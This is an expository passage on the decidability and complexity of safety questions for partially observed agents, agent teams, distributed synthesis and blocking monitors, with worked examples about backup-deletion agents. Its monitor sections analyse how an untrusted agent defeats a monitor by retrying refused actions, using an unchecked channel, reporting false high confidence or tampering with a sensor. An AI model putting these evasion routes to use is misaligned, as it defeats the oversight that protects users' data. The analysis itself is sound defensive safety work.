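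*Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) gives a self-contained version of Condon and Lipton's proof. The proof uses a two-counter machine, a program whose only memory is two whole numbers and its current place in the program. The machine can raise or lower each number by 1 and test whether it is zero. Marvin Minsky showed in 1961 that such machines can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can always tell whether one will halt.

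The blind agent must write out a run of the machine from start to halt, one symbol per step. It writes a counter value of 10 as ten identical symbols. The automaton can easily check that the instructions come in a permitted order, but it cannot directly check that a counter has changed by the right amount, because counter values can be arbitrarily large and the automaton has only finitely many states.

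Coin flips make this check possible. Suppose the automaton has to compare a block of i symbols with a block of j symbols. It flips four coins and remembers, for each, only whether every flip so far has been heads:

- It flips the red coin twice for each symbol in the first block.
- It flips the orange coin twice for each symbol in the second block.
- It flips the blue and green coins once each for every symbol in either block.

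If the blocks are equally long, all four coins get the same number of flips, so an unbroken run of heads is as likely on red or orange as on blue or green. If the lengths are 10 and 22, red gets 20 flips, while blue and green get 32 each. An unbroken run on red or orange is then about 2,000 times as likely as one on blue or green. The automaton also tracks the difference in length modulo 12, which detects any difference smaller than 12.

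A comparison counts as "same" if blue or green has an unbroken streak of heads and neither red nor orange does, and as "different" if red or orange has one and neither blue nor green does. The written run counts as correct if every comparison is "same", and as incorrect if every comparison is "different". In nearly every attempt, neither happens, and the agent writes out the run again. The two verdicts are equally likely for a genuine run, but if the run contains even one error, "incorrect" is at least 2,048 times as likely as "correct".

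The agent reaches its goal at the first "correct" and fails after ten verdicts of "incorrect". If the machine halts, the agent can succeed with probability above 0.99 by repeating a genuine run often enough, since the chance of getting ten "incorrect" verdicts first is 1/1,024. If the machine never halts, there is no genuine run to write, and every sequence of actions succeeds with probability below 0.01. An algorithm that could always distinguish these two cases would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

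The gap also rules out approximation. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (2026) cites Madani, Hanks and Condon for the result that no algorithm can always estimate the best chance of reaching a goal to within 1/3. Rote adjusts the numbers in the construction to bring the probabilities in the two cases as close to 1 and 0 as desired, which rules out any fixed error below 1/2.

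The agents in this proof do not resemble practical ones. Rote estimates that a machine that halts after m steps requires about 5 × 4^(m²) copies of its run, or about 8 × 10^60 for ten steps. The worlds, however, can be small. Using a different proof, Rote shows that the question remains undecidable for one fixed automaton with 11 states and 53 symbols, when only the starting distribution varies.

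### Probabilities as close to 1 as desired

This construction does not settle the limit-sure question, because even an agent with a genuine run to copy fails with probability at least 1/1,024. Gimbert and Oualhadj proved in 2010 that the limit-sure question is also undecidable for probabilistic automata. A short argument for this result uses another race between unlikely events.

Whether an automaton accepts some word with probability above 1/2 is undecidable. We can build a new world around such an automaton in which each round begins with a hidden coin flip. The agent, still blind, then feeds a word to the automaton n times.

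- After heads, the agent reaches its goal if the automaton accepts all n times.
- After tails, the agent fails for good if the automaton rejects all n times.
- In every other case, a new round begins.

If the automaton accepts some word with probability 0.6, the agent can use that word with n = 20. In each round, success is (0.6/0.4)^20, or about 3,300, times as likely as failure. Increasing n makes this ratio as large as desired, so with enough rounds the agent can bring its success probability as close to 1 as it likes. If the automaton accepts no word with probability above 1/2, failure is at least as likely as success in every round, so the agent's overall chance of success never exceeds 1/2. An algorithm that answered the limit-sure question for the new world would therefore also answer the undecidable question about the automaton.

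For parity objectives, restricting the agent to finite-state controllers makes the almost-sure question decidable. However, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) note in *Revealing POMDPs* that the limit-sure question and the problem of estimating the best probability remain undecidable under that restriction.

### Staying safe and reaching a goal

Safety alone is more tractable. The table combines results listed by Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol and by Asadi and colleagues with an approximation result from *Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues, 2020).

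| Question | Reaching a goal | Staying safe forever |
|---|---|---|
| Does one policy succeed with probability 1? | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Do policies succeed with probability as close to 1 as desired? | Undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |
| Does some policy meet a given threshold below 1? | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| What is the best probability, to within a chosen error? | No algorithm | An algorithm exists |

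Limit-sure and almost-sure safety coincide. Bertrand and colleagues recall a theorem which implies that there is always a policy that attains the lowest possible risk of entering Bad. So if policies can bring that risk arbitrarily close to zero, some policy has zero risk. The deletion procedure on sets of states can determine whether such a policy exists.

The threshold question for safety is undecidable for a much narrower reason than the threshold question for reaching a goal. Let vₙ be the best chance of staying safe for n steps, which a program can compute for each n. As n grows, vₙ never rises, and it approaches v, the best chance of staying safe forever. In the server example, the server is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and a faulty server crashes with probability 1/2 each day, so v₁ = 0.75, v₂ = 0.625 and v₃ = 0.5625, and the limit is 0.5. A required probability of 0.6 can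 be met for two days but not for three, which proves that it is unattainable.

If no plan can meet the safety requirement, a search of this kind will eventually show it. *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of Randomization in Finite State Monitors*, by Chadha, Sistla and Viswanathan, proves this for automata with a permanent reject state, which correspond to blind agents trying to stay safe. Suppose that for every n, some plan keeps the risk at or below a limit x for n steps. These plans form an infinite tree in which each plan branches into finitely many one-step continuations. By König's lemma, the tree contains an endless path, which is a plan whose risk never exceeds x. So if no endless plan meets the requirement, there is a finite step by which every plan has broken it.

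No finite list of values vₙ can establish that the agent can meet a requirement. In the server example, vₙ stays above 0.5 however long the program runs. A second search can usually help. Chadha and colleagues prove that if some plan's risk is strictly below the limit, a program can eventually prove it. For POMDPs in general, the search through finite-state controllers does the same. In the server example, this search succeeds even at a threshold of exactly 0.5, because the linear equations give that value directly.

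In the only remaining case, the best chance of staying safe equals the threshold exactly and no finite-state controller attains it, so both searches run forever. Such worlds must exist, because otherwise running the two searches side by side would decide the question, and Chadha and colleagues prove that no algorithm can.

Their proof shows how fine the distinction can be. They again start from an automaton and the question of whether it accepts some word with probability above 1/2. In the new world, each symbol the agent plays makes it permanently safe with probability 1/3, sends it to Bad with probability 1/3, and otherwise advances the automaton. If the agent never stops, its risk is exactly 1/2. If it stops after a word that the automaton accepts with probability ρ, it is safe when the automaton accepts, and its total risk is

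1/2 − (ρ − 1/2) / 3^L

where L is the length of the word. For a word of 20 symbols and ρ = 0.9, this is lower than 1/2 by about 10^(−10). No algorithm can always tell whether such a tiny improvement is available.

A certifier that tolerates a small error can avoid this problem. The values vₙ give upper bounds on the best chance of staying safe, and finite-state controllers give lower bounds. These bounds eventually come within any chosen distance of each other, but this may take a very long time because even a rough estimate is EXPTIME-hard to compute.

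Allowing a tolerance does not help when the agent must reach a goal. A program can confirm that some policy beats the threshold by finding one, but if the search finds nothing, the best success probability might still be 0.999 or 0.001. The backup agent's requirement, to reach "done" without a loss, is one of these harder problems. A certifier who wants an agent to be useful as well as safe therefore has no general approximation algorithm.

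### Deadlines and other restrictions

The simplest remedy is to put a time limit in the guarantee. A program can check whether some policy finishes without a loss within five readings with probability at least 0.99, although the check may be too slow to be practical in a large model. The time limit has to be stated with the result, since a guarantee for 1,000 steps does not cover step 1,001.

A random stopping time works almost as well. If each step has a 1% chance of ending the run, only about 1 run in 23,000 lasts more than 1,000 steps. A calculation that covers only the first 1,000 steps therefore misses at most 0.00005 of the success probability. This is the usual justification for discounting, which gives later rewards geometrically less weight. Discounted values can be approximated to any precision, but Golowich and colleagues note that the exact threshold question is undecidable even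 with discounting.

Without a time limit, a numerical guarantee needs some other kind of structure. The certifier may already have a finite-state controller, in which case the linear equations give its exact risk over an unlimited run, or the world itself may be restricted. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) studies worlds that keep revealing their true state from time to time. Asadi and colleagues show that in a class of such worlds, an exponential-time algorithm can estimate the best chance of reaching a goal.

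For models without such structure, *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) describes software that approximates the best probability and constructs good policies that may not be optimal.

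## Proofs about several agents with different information

An algorithm can always determine whether a single agent can avoid harm with certainty, although this may take exponential time. For two agents that see different things, no such algorithm exists. Limiting how long the agents act makes the question decidable, but provably not in polynomial time. For one agent with the same limit, ruling out a polynomial-time algorithm depends on the assumption that P ≠ PSPACE.

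### Two agents and two status lights

Suppose two agents look after the same file and cannot communicate. Each reads its own status light, with the usual 10% error rate, and must eventually delete or overwrite the file. A wrong action by either agent loses data, so the pair fails if their final actions disagree or are both wrong.

With one reading each, the agents do best if each acts on its own reading, and they succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With two readings each, an agent may see one green and one red. A lone agent would then do equally well with either action, but the pair's chance of success depends on how each agent breaks the tie. They succeed with probability 0.818 if both delete after a tie, and 0.802 if one deletes and the other overwrites. A single agent that saw all four readings would succeed with probability 0.972. To reach 0.99 with equal numbers of readings, the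 pair needs seven each, or 14 in total, while a single agent needs five.

An agent's best action now depends on its partner's rule as well as its own belief about the backup. After one red reading, an agent believes with probability 0.9 that there is no backup. If its partner follows its own light, the agent should overwrite. But if its partner always deletes, the pair can succeed only when there is a backup, so the agent should delete too, despite the red reading. When both always delete, they succeed only half the time, but neither can improve that rate by changing only its own rule.

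Each agent has to predict what the other will do, which depends on what the other has seen. After one green reading, an agent can work out that its partner's first reading is green with probability 0.82. But the partner is making a similar estimate, which the first agent must also estimate, and so on without end. The agents have separate beliefs and no common one on which both could base their decisions. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a survey, attributes the jump from PSPACE to NEXP to this lack of a common belief.

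### Teams with a time limit

The standard model for such a team is the decentralized POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2000) defines it as a POMDP in which the next state depends on the actions of all m agents and each agent i receives its own observation zᵢ. The agents share a reward. A local policy maps one agent's history of observations to its next action, and a joint policy is one local policy for each agent. The problem is to decide whether some joint policy earns at least a given amount within T steps, where T is smaller than the number of states.

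One agent with five readings can see 32 possible sequences of colours, and a program can find the best final action after each sequence separately. With two agents, the best action after one sequence depends on what the partner does after all of its own sequences. Each agent has 2^32 possible rules for turning five readings into a final action, so there are 2^64, or about 1.8 × 10^19, pairs of rules.

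Bernstein and colleagues proved that the problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents. Their proof resembles questioning two witnesses in separate rooms. It starts from the problem of deciding whether an n × n grid can be covered with tiles of a few types, given rules about which types may be neighbours and which type goes in the first corner. This tiling problem is NEXP-complete when the width n is written in binary, which lets a description of a few lines specify a grid a million cells wide.

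In the Dec-POMDP built from this puzzle, the environment picks two cells at random and reveals one to each agent, bit by bit. Each agent then names a tile for its cell. The team fails in any of these cases:

- The two cells are the same, but the agents name different tiles.
- An agent's cell is the first corner, and it names the wrong tile.
- The two cells are neighbours, and the tiles may not be next to each other.

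If a valid tiling exists, both agents can answer from it and never fail. Conversely, if the agents never fail, their answers form a valid tiling. Neither agent knows which cell the other was asked about, so each needs a fixed answer for every cell, and the checks force the two sets of answers to agree and to obey the tiling rules.

A single agent that saw both cells could pass by choosing two compatible tiles for each question, without having an overall tiling. The problem is therefore hard because the agents are separated. The world stays small because it does not store the cells' positions. As the bits arrive, it tracks only whether the two cells are equal or adjacent and whether the first is the corner.

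The problem is in NEXP because one can write down a joint policy, which may be exponentially long, and check it in exponential time. In 2002, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues extended the hardness result to two agents who would always know the full state if they could pool their observations.

### Approximate answers and easier teams

*The Complexity of Multiagent Systems* (Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein, 2003) showed that even approximating the best joint policy is NEXP-hard. The tiling proof alone does not show this, because when no valid tiling exists, the agents might still fail on only one pair of cells out of n^4, which is about 10^24 for a grid a million cells wide.

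Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in 1991 that a polynomial-time examiner can check an exponentially long proof by questioning two witnesses who cannot communicate. The witnesses must answer from a redundant version of the proof, in which even a tiny error affects many places. If the claim is false, the examiner therefore has a substantial chance of catching them, whatever they say.

Some restrictions make the problem easier. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein consider agents that each affect and observe only their own part of the world, and whose combined observations reveal the full state. Only the shared reward connects the agents, and the problem becomes NP-complete. Giving the agents a goal state to reach, however, does not lower the complexity.

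For large teams of interchangeable agents, *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (Karabulut and Braun, 2026) counts how many agents follow each policy and ignores which agents they are. Suppose 100 agents each read a light once and follow one of four rules: follow the light, do the opposite, always delete or always overwrite. There are 4^100, or about 1.6 × 10^60, ways to assign rules to agents, but only 176,851 ways to divide the agents among the rules. Counting this way makes large teams manageable but does not help with long runs, because the number of rules per agent still grows doubly exponentially with the number of readings.

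As with one agent, worst-case hardness does not mean that a given task is hard. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026) makes this point about benchmarks for teams of learning agents and proposes ways to measure how much a task depends on hidden information and coordination.

### Why safety forever becomes undecidable

Without a time limit, the threshold question is undecidable for teams because it is already undecidable for a POMDP, which is a Dec-POMDP with one agent. Certain safety, however, is decidable for one agent. In *Multiple-person alternation*, Peterson and Reif (1979) found that the outcome of a team game with hidden information can be undecidable even with three players and a fixed amount of memory.

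*Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (Dima and Ţiplea, 2011) gives a detailed proof in which two agents only have to avoid an error state. The proof relies on chains of runs that look alike. Suppose agent 1 cannot tell run A from run B, and agent 2 cannot tell run B from run C. Whatever agent 1 must do in A, it will also do in B. That can determine what agent 2 must do in B, and agent 2 will then do the same in C. A requirement in A can therefore affect C, even though neither agent would confuse A with C.

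Finitely many belief supports are enough to summarise the runs that look alike to a single agent. With two agents, chains of look-alike runs can grow without limit, which lets the team simulate a Turing machine, a simple computer with an unlimited tape.

In the proof, different possible runs represent different cells of the tape. A third agent, which stands for the environment, determines which run actually happens. When the machine has to move right from a cell, the simulation works as follows:

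1. In the run for that cell, agent 1 must name the machine's next instruction to avoid the error state.
2. Agent 1 cannot distinguish this run from a neighbouring one, so it names the same instruction there. This changes the state of the neighbouring run.
3. In that neighbouring run, agent 2 must now repeat the instruction to avoid the error state.
4. Agent 2 cannot distinguish that run from the run for the next cell, so it repeats the instruction there too, and the machine's reading head arrives at the next cell.

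When the machine moves left, the agents exchange roles. If the machine halts, no instruction is available and the team reaches the error state. The agents can therefore stay safe forever if and only if the machine never halts, and no algorithm can determine this for every machine.

The same result applies to Dec-POMDPs, because random choices can replace the third agent's when the goal is almost-sure safety.

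Dima and Ţiplea stated their theorem for alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which has formulas such as "agents 1 and 2 have a joint strategy that keeps the system out of the error state forever". The theorem implies that no algorithm can always determine whether an ATL formula is true in a given model (model checking) when agents see only part of the system and remember everything they have seen.

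### Building distributed programs from a specification

The same obstacle arises in distributed synthesis, the automatic generation of distributed software. The input is a specification and a diagram of which processes receive which signals. The task is to produce a program for each process so that together they satisfy the specification whatever the environment does, or to report that no such programs exist. Pnueli and Rosner (1990), in *Distributed reactive systems are hard to synthesize*, proved that this problem is undecidable, even for two processes with separate inputs and no communication.

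Finkbeiner and Schewe (2005), in *Uniform Distributed Synthesis*, give a proof that again resembles separate questioning. After a start signal, each process must write out the successive configurations of a Turing machine, each a complete snapshot of its tape and internal state. The environment chooses when each process starts, and neither process can see when the other started. If one starts exactly one configuration after the other, the specification requires their outputs to stay one machine step apart. If either process wrote a false configuration, some choice of starting times would violate the specification, so both must write out the true computation, however long it is.

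The specification can then require this computation to halt. In Finkbeiner and Schewe's version, both processes must keep returning to an output that signals the end of the computation, so programs that satisfy the specification exist if and only if the machine halts.

### Opponents and agents with other goals

Adding opponents does not cause the same difficulty as dividing a team. Reif and Peterson (1981), in *Decision Algorithms for Multiplayer Games of Incomplete Information*, note that replacing all the opponents with a single one who sees everything does not change whether the team has a winning strategy. This is because a winning strategy must work against every legal sequence of moves, including one that an ignorant opponent makes by luck.

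An opponent's ignorance can matter if the team may act at random and needs to win only with probability 1, as in the game with three coins. Partial-observation stochastic games combine chance, opponents and hidden information. When two or more agents with different information are on the same side, these games include the safety problem for Dec-POMDPs and so are also undecidable. *Constraint Logic*, which describes many kinds of games in one framework, finds the same pattern for team games with hidden information, which correspond to NEXP when their length is bounded and are undecidable when it is not. This holds even if the players always move in a fixed rotation.

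*Hidden-Role Games* studies games such as Avalon, in which a few players secretly work against the rest of their team. It finds that the best strategies can be computed efficiently in certain cases, including Avalon, but that in most others the problem is at least NP-hard or coNP-hard (hard for the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs). The definition of a good strategy also depends on whether players can talk in private.

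### Putting the agents in order of information

The best-known way to make these problems decidable is to order the agents so that each one knows everything the next one knows. Reif and Peterson call such games hierarchical. Their algorithm starts with the best-informed agents that still lack some information. It replaces each position with a set of positions those agents cannot tell apart, as in the belief-support construction for one agent, and then moves to the next level.

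Each level adds an exponential to the running time. The 15 nonempty sets of states in the backup example form 32,767 nonempty sets of sets, and the number of sets at the next level has 9,864 digits. These are upper limits on what an algorithm might have to examine, but Reif and Peterson say that their time bound is asymptotically optimal, so the growth is unavoidable in the worst case. Any number of agents with identical information count as a single level.

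Finkbeiner and Schewe found exactly which diagrams of processes have this kind of order. They define an information fork as two processes that each receive something from the environment that the other cannot deduce. Synthesis is decidable if and only if there is no information fork, and a program can check for one quickly. For example, the two-process system becomes decidable if one process also receives the other's input. *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) shows that formulas in a more expressive version of ATL also become checkable when the agents' observations form a hierarchy.

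*Hierarchical Information and the Synthesis of Distributed Strategies* (2015) proves decidability for some games in which the best-informed agent changes during play, or in which the ordering of agents by information temporarily breaks down. For teams with a time limit, *Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs* (2024) uses this ordering to choose one agent's action at a time without losing optimality, which avoids a step of doubly exponential complexity.

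Ordering agents by how much they know also helps when they have different goals. *Bayesian games with nested information* (Jacobovic, Levy and Solan, 2026) proves that if each player knows the private information of all later players, a Bayesian equilibrium exists under mild conditions. In such an equilibrium, no player can expect to gain by changing only their own strategy. An equilibrium can still be a bad outcome, as when both backup agents always delete.

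### Making messages public

If every agent receives every observation, the team can act as a single agent with several sets of controls. In the backup example, sharing the readings gives the agents more evidence. Sharing observations also puts the general problem in a lower complexity class. The table assumes two readings from each light.

| What the agents see | Best chance of success | Deciding in general whether such a team can stay safe forever |
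|---|---|---|
| Each sees only its own light | 0.818 | Undecidable |
| One sees both lights, the other only its own | 0.900 | Doubly exponential time |
| Both see both lights | 0.972 | EXPTIME-complete |

In the second row, a disagreement always loses data, so the better-informed agent should ignore its extra readings and copy its partner's action. Those readings are useful only if the agent can share them with its partner.

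This remedy works only if the agents share the information behind their decisions. Finkbeiner and Schewe prove that the two-process problem remains undecidable even if each process can read everything the other writes. In their construction, the environment also gives each process a secret key, and the specification applies to the decoded outputs, so the processes can read each other's messages but learn nothing from them. If agents' inputs stay private, a public log of their messages may leave the problem just as hard.

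The deletion procedure for one agent also works for several agents if their actions are public and their private information is limited from the start. Suppose each backup agent reads its light once in private, and everything after that is public. An imaginary coordinator who sees only the public events could give each agent a rule, such as "delete if you saw green". The coordinator would need to track only which combinations of states and private readings are still possible. There are finitely many combinations, so the one-agent procedure applies.

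Synthesis can also be undecidable when messages may be lost. Bollig, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries* for two processes that send each other everything they know in every round. At least one of the two messages always arrives, but a sender does not find out immediately whether its own message did. The result holds even for a safety requirement, and they checked the proof by computer.

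The proof uses the uncertainty about delivery as memory. Each round has three possible outcomes, so r rounds give 3^r delivery histories. These form a chain in which any two neighbours look the same to one of the processes. To store the number c, the processes mark a fraction 3^(−c) of the histories through their outputs. The number of histories triples each round, so keeping the number of marked histories the same raises c by 1, and tripling it leaves c unchanged. This lets two processes with finitely many outputs simulate a machine with unlimited counters.

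Bollig and colleagues also showed that, for any pattern of message loss that a finite automaton can describe, the problem is decidable exactly when the two processes can agree on a common value within a fixed number of rounds from any point in a run. The condition is different with acknowledgements, which let both processes learn immediately which messages arrived. Bérard and colleagues showed in 2022 that synthesis is then decidable exactly when there is a limit on the number of consecutive rounds in which every message is lost.

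In another model, agents exchange information only when they meet, and they then share their full histories. *Distributed synthesis for acyclic architectures* (2014) proves that synthesis in this model is decidable if the connections between processes form a tree and each process has its own requirement. Synthesis takes k-fold exponential time for a tree of depth k, so it takes only single exponential time for a server whose clients do not talk to one another. But Bollig and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Hugo Gimbert that the problem is undecidable in general.

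### Limiting what the agents remember

Another remedy is to restrict each agent to its last m observations. This leaves finitely many joint strategies, and Reif and Peterson show that a program can search them using memory exponential in m. In the backup example, short memories are enough, because the pair succeeds with probability 0.993 if each agent acts as soon as its last three readings agree.

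As with finite-state controllers for one agent, the restriction can change the answer from "yes" to "no". Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* describes a practical version called bounded synthesis, which looks for small programs first and then gradually raises the size limit. For distributed systems with an information fork, this method finds a finite-memory solution if one exists, but may otherwise run forever.

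*Symmetric Synthesis* (2017) proves that requiring several processes to run the same program can make synthesis undecidable even when there is no information fork, although it leaves only one program to find.

### Certifying a group of AI agents

These theorems are about finding a safe team. If a company has already chosen its agents, and each is a known finite-state controller, the linear equations for one controller still work, with one equation for each combination of a world state and one memory node per agent. The number of equations therefore grows exponentially with the number of agents. For example, the backup controller that waits for a lead of two has five nodes, so ten copies have 5^10, or about 9.8 million, joint memory states.

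The certifier has to check the agents together because agents that are safe separately may be unsafe in combination. Suppose two servers each hold a copy of a file, and a different agent is responsible for freeing space on each server. Each agent would pass a test in which the other does nothing, because deleting one copy is safe while the other remains, but together they could delete both copies.

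Small risks also add up across agents. If ten agents each wait for a lead of two on their own light and any wrong action loses data, the group succeeds 88% of the time, compared with 98.8% for one agent. Requiring a lead of three raises the group's success rate to 98.6%, which is still below a requirement of 99%.

A certifier can reduce the problem by fixing agents one at a time. Once an agent's program is known, it becomes part of the other agents' environment, and Finkbeiner and Schewe note that fixing enough programs removes every information fork. But the result depends on which programs were fixed. If the first backup agent always deletes, the best possible partner also always deletes, and a search over partners will never find the pair that follows the lights. A later update to one agent, even an improvement, can also invalidate the certificate for the whole group.

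## Proofs about monitors that see part of the state

Since it can be impossible to decide whether a safe agent or team exists, a company may prefer to certify something simpler. It can put a monitor between an untrusted agent and its tools, let the monitor block unsafe actions, and prove properties of the monitor alone. But the monitor usually sees only part of the state too.

A monitor can fail for lack of information or for lack of computing power. If it relies on a status light to tell whether a backup exists, and the light is disconnected, no amount of computing will reveal the answer, and the monitor needs a better sensor. If a display instead shows a long logical formula that has a solution exactly when the backup exists, the monitor has enough information but may need a better algorithm to work out the answer in time.

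### How well the observations separate two situations

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, proved a limit that holds for every monitor, however powerful its computer. Take two situations and an action that is safe in the first but unsafe in the second, such as deleting a file with and without a backup. Three numbers matter:

- ᾱ is the chance that the monitor admits an unsafe action in the second situation.
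- β is the chance that it refuses the safe action in the first.
- δ is the total variation distance between what the monitor sees in the two situations. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two situations give to any one event.

The theorem is that

ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1

The monitor admits the action with probability at least 1 − β in the first situation and at most ᾱ in the second, where admitting it is an error. These probabilities therefore differ by at least 1 − β − ᾱ. They also differ by at most δ, because the monitor's decision depends only on what it sees (and perhaps on its own coin flips). Hence 1 − β − ᾱ ≤ δ.

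A single reading of the status light is green with probability 0.9 if there is a backup and 0.1 if there isn't, so δ = 0.8 and the two error rates must add up to at least 0.2.

| Readings | δ | Smallest possible ᾱ + β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.944 | 0.056 |
| 5 | 0.983 | 0.017 |

A majority vote attains the bound. With three readings, it admits a wrong deletion with probability 0.028 and refuses a right one with probability 0.028, for a total of 0.056. No monitor can do better, because the vote admits a deletion exactly when the readings are more likely with a backup than without one.

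A second reading doesn't lower ᾱ + β, but it allows a different split between the two. If the monitor admits a deletion only after two greens, ᾱ falls to 0.01 and β rises to 0.19. If the light is stuck, δ stays at 0.8 however long the monitor waits. If the light is disconnected, δ is 0, and a monitor that never admits a wrong deletion can't admit any right ones.

The theorem also covers monitors that actively probe the system. Choosing a cleverer sequence of probes doesn't help if no probe can tell two states apart. For sensors with normally distributed noise, Wan and colleagues derive an upper bound on δ that grows only with the square root of the number of readings.

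Safe operation is still possible, because the theorem applies only to actions that are safe in one situation and unsafe in the other. Designers can rule out the dangerous situation beforehand, for example by giving the agent only files that another program has just backed up. The monitor can also restrict the agent to actions that are safe either way, such as moving the file to a recycling folder. If there are none, it can hand control to a separately certified fallback, such as leaving the file alone and asking a person. Wan and colleagues note that these options are exhaustive only if the certifier requires worst-case safety. A certifier who tolerates some risk can also let the monitor act on strong evidence, as the backup monitor does when one colour leads by three.

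### Agents that try again

Even a well-calibrated monitor can fail if the agent may retry. Suppose the monitor tests each proposed action separately, and each test wrongly admits an unsafe action 5% of the time. Wan and colleagues consider an agent that proposes one unsafe action after another until the monitor admits one. If the errors are independent, the chance that an unsafe action gets through within k tries is

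1 − 0.95^k

which is 0.40 after 10 tries and 0.92 after 50. The agent need not be malicious, since many planners simply propose something else after a refusal. The size of the effect depends on how the errors are related. If every test makes the same error at the same time, the risk stays at 5%. If the errors never coincide, it is 50% after 10 tries and reaches 100% after 20.

The same thing happens when an agent keeps asking to delete a file that has no backup. Suppose the monitor takes a fresh reading at each request and allows the deletion if the light is green. Each request has a 10% chance of success, so the agent has a 65% chance of deleting the file within ten requests.

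A monitor that remembers its earlier readings avoids this. Let p be the chance that green readings ever outnumber red ones by one when there is no backup. Either the first reading is green, or it is red and green readings must then outnumber red ones by two, so p = 0.1 + 0.9p². The relevant solution is p = 1/9. The chance that green readings ever outnumber red ones by three is therefore at most 1/9³ = 1/729, even if the agent keeps asking forever.

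If the agent can choose among many files, the monitor has to limit the chance of making an error on even one of them. Wan and colleagues propose that the monitor announce a set of admitted actions before the agent chooses, and they count it as a failure if the set contains any unsafe action. They prove that, for the worst possible agent, the probability of carrying out an unsafe proposal equals the probability of such a failure. The agent can carry out only proposals from the set, so the probability can't be higher, and a hostile agent that knew the true state would reach it by picking an unsafe action whenever the set contained one.

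To build such a set, the monitor first finds a range of states that contains the true one with high probability. It then admits only actions safe in every state in that range. Whenever the range contains the true state, all the admitted actions are safe, so the number of retries no longer matters. The range has to cover all the unknowns together. Wan and colleagues give the example of 13 independent quantities, each with a 95% interval. The chance that all 13 intervals contain the true values is only 51%.

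For 50 files, each with its own light, a monitor that waits for green to lead by three has a total risk of up to 50/729, or 6.9%. Waiting for a lead of four reduces this to 50/6,561, or 0.8%. Each increase of one in the required lead adds only 1.25 readings on average for a file that has a backup.

The risk over a whole run is at most Γ + η if the monitor computes its set without further error. Γ is the chance that the true state ever falls outside the monitor's range, and η is the remaining risk in the design, such as a fallback that fails. The bound holds for every agent, so a company could retrain or replace its agent without repeating the safety argument, and a worse agent would only cause more refusals.

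This guarantee depends on several assumptions, most importantly that the agent has no other way to act. A monitor that checks deletion commands does not protect a file if the agent can overwrite it with a blank version without passing the same check. If an agent can get around the monitor 1% of the time, the overall risk is at least 1% of the agent's own rate of unsafe actions. A rule that waives the check when the agent reports high confidence also creates a bypass, because an unsafe agent can always report high confidence.

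The monitor must also have correct information about which actions are safe in which states, and its range of possible states must be reliable whatever the agent does. An agent that could tamper with the light would break this condition, and an agent that behaves differently from the one engineers used to calibrate the monitor might break it too. Finally, the theorem assumes a single monitor. If several monitors each guard a different channel, one monitor's inferences can depend on what the others would do, and the proof no longer applies.

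### Supervisors that block events

Since the 1980s, control theorists have studied monitors that block actions, which they call supervisors. In the standard model, due to Ramadge and Wonham, a system produces a sequence of events without assigned probabilities. The supervisor sees only some events. It can disable some events, such as a deletion, but not others, such as a disk failure.

Suppose the supervisor has to allow exactly the event sequences in a given set K. It must never need to stop an event that it can't disable. It must also meet the supervisory observability condition, which says that histories that look alike never demand conflicting decisions:

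if s and s′ are in K and look the same to the supervisor, and K allows the event σ after s, then K also allows σ after s′ whenever σ is possible there

Here σ is any event that the supervisor can disable. A specification that allows deletion exactly when there is a backup meets this condition with a perfect light, but not with the noisy light, which can be green whether or not there is a backup. The condition does not depend on how unlikely a wrong reading is. Wan and colleagues describe the δ = 0 case of their bound as the statistical counterpart of this condition.

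Tsitsiklis (1987) showed in *On the Control of Discrete-Event Dynamical Systems* that a program can check the condition in polynomial time. The program follows two histories that look alike and searches for a point where K treats them differently. It needs to remember only the current states, so the number of combinations is polynomial.

The supervisor can be exponentially larger than the system. In Tsitsiklis's example, a hidden event first picks a position from 1 to n and a value, 0 or 1. The system then emits n bits, and the bit at the hidden position equals the hidden value. The supervisor observes the position only after all n bits have been emitted, and it must then block one of two events depending on the value, so it has to store all n bits. For n = 20, the system has fewer than 1,000 states, but the supervisor needs 2^20, or 1,048,576.

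This is a serious obstacle for engineers who want to write the supervisor out as a table and inspect it. Running the supervisor is still easy, because it needs only 20 bits of memory. For an exact specification, it can track which states are currently possible and compute each decision as it goes.

The problem becomes harder when the specification leaves the supervisor a choice. Tsitsiklis considered a supervisor that must allow every sequence in one set and none outside a second set. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always decide whether such a supervisor exists. In his proof, the supervisor may have to block a harmless event to learn from what happens instead, so it has to plan what it will observe.

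The problem is PSPACE-hard if the supervisor must keep the system within a specification and always leave at least one event possible. Without the second requirement, a supervisor could often satisfy the first by disabling every event it can.

### Several supervisors and separate logs

Rudie and Willems (1993) extended Tsitsiklis's results to several supervisors with different views. If the supervisors must enforce an exact specification, the main condition is co-observability, which means that whenever an event must not happen, at least one supervisor that can block it must be able to tell that it should be blocked. *Deciding Co-observability is PSPACE-Complete* (2003) shows that an algorithm can always check this condition, but probably not in polynomial time.

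Komenda and Masopust note in *A bridge between decentralized and coordination control* that it is undecidable whether suitable supervisors exist if they only have to keep the system within the specification and able to finish its task.

Some monitoring problems are undecidable even when the monitors only observe. Tripakis (2001) proved this in *Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control* for observers who each record part of a run and later send their complete records to one investigator. With two or more observers, no algorithm can always determine whether the records will be enough to tell good runs from bad ones.

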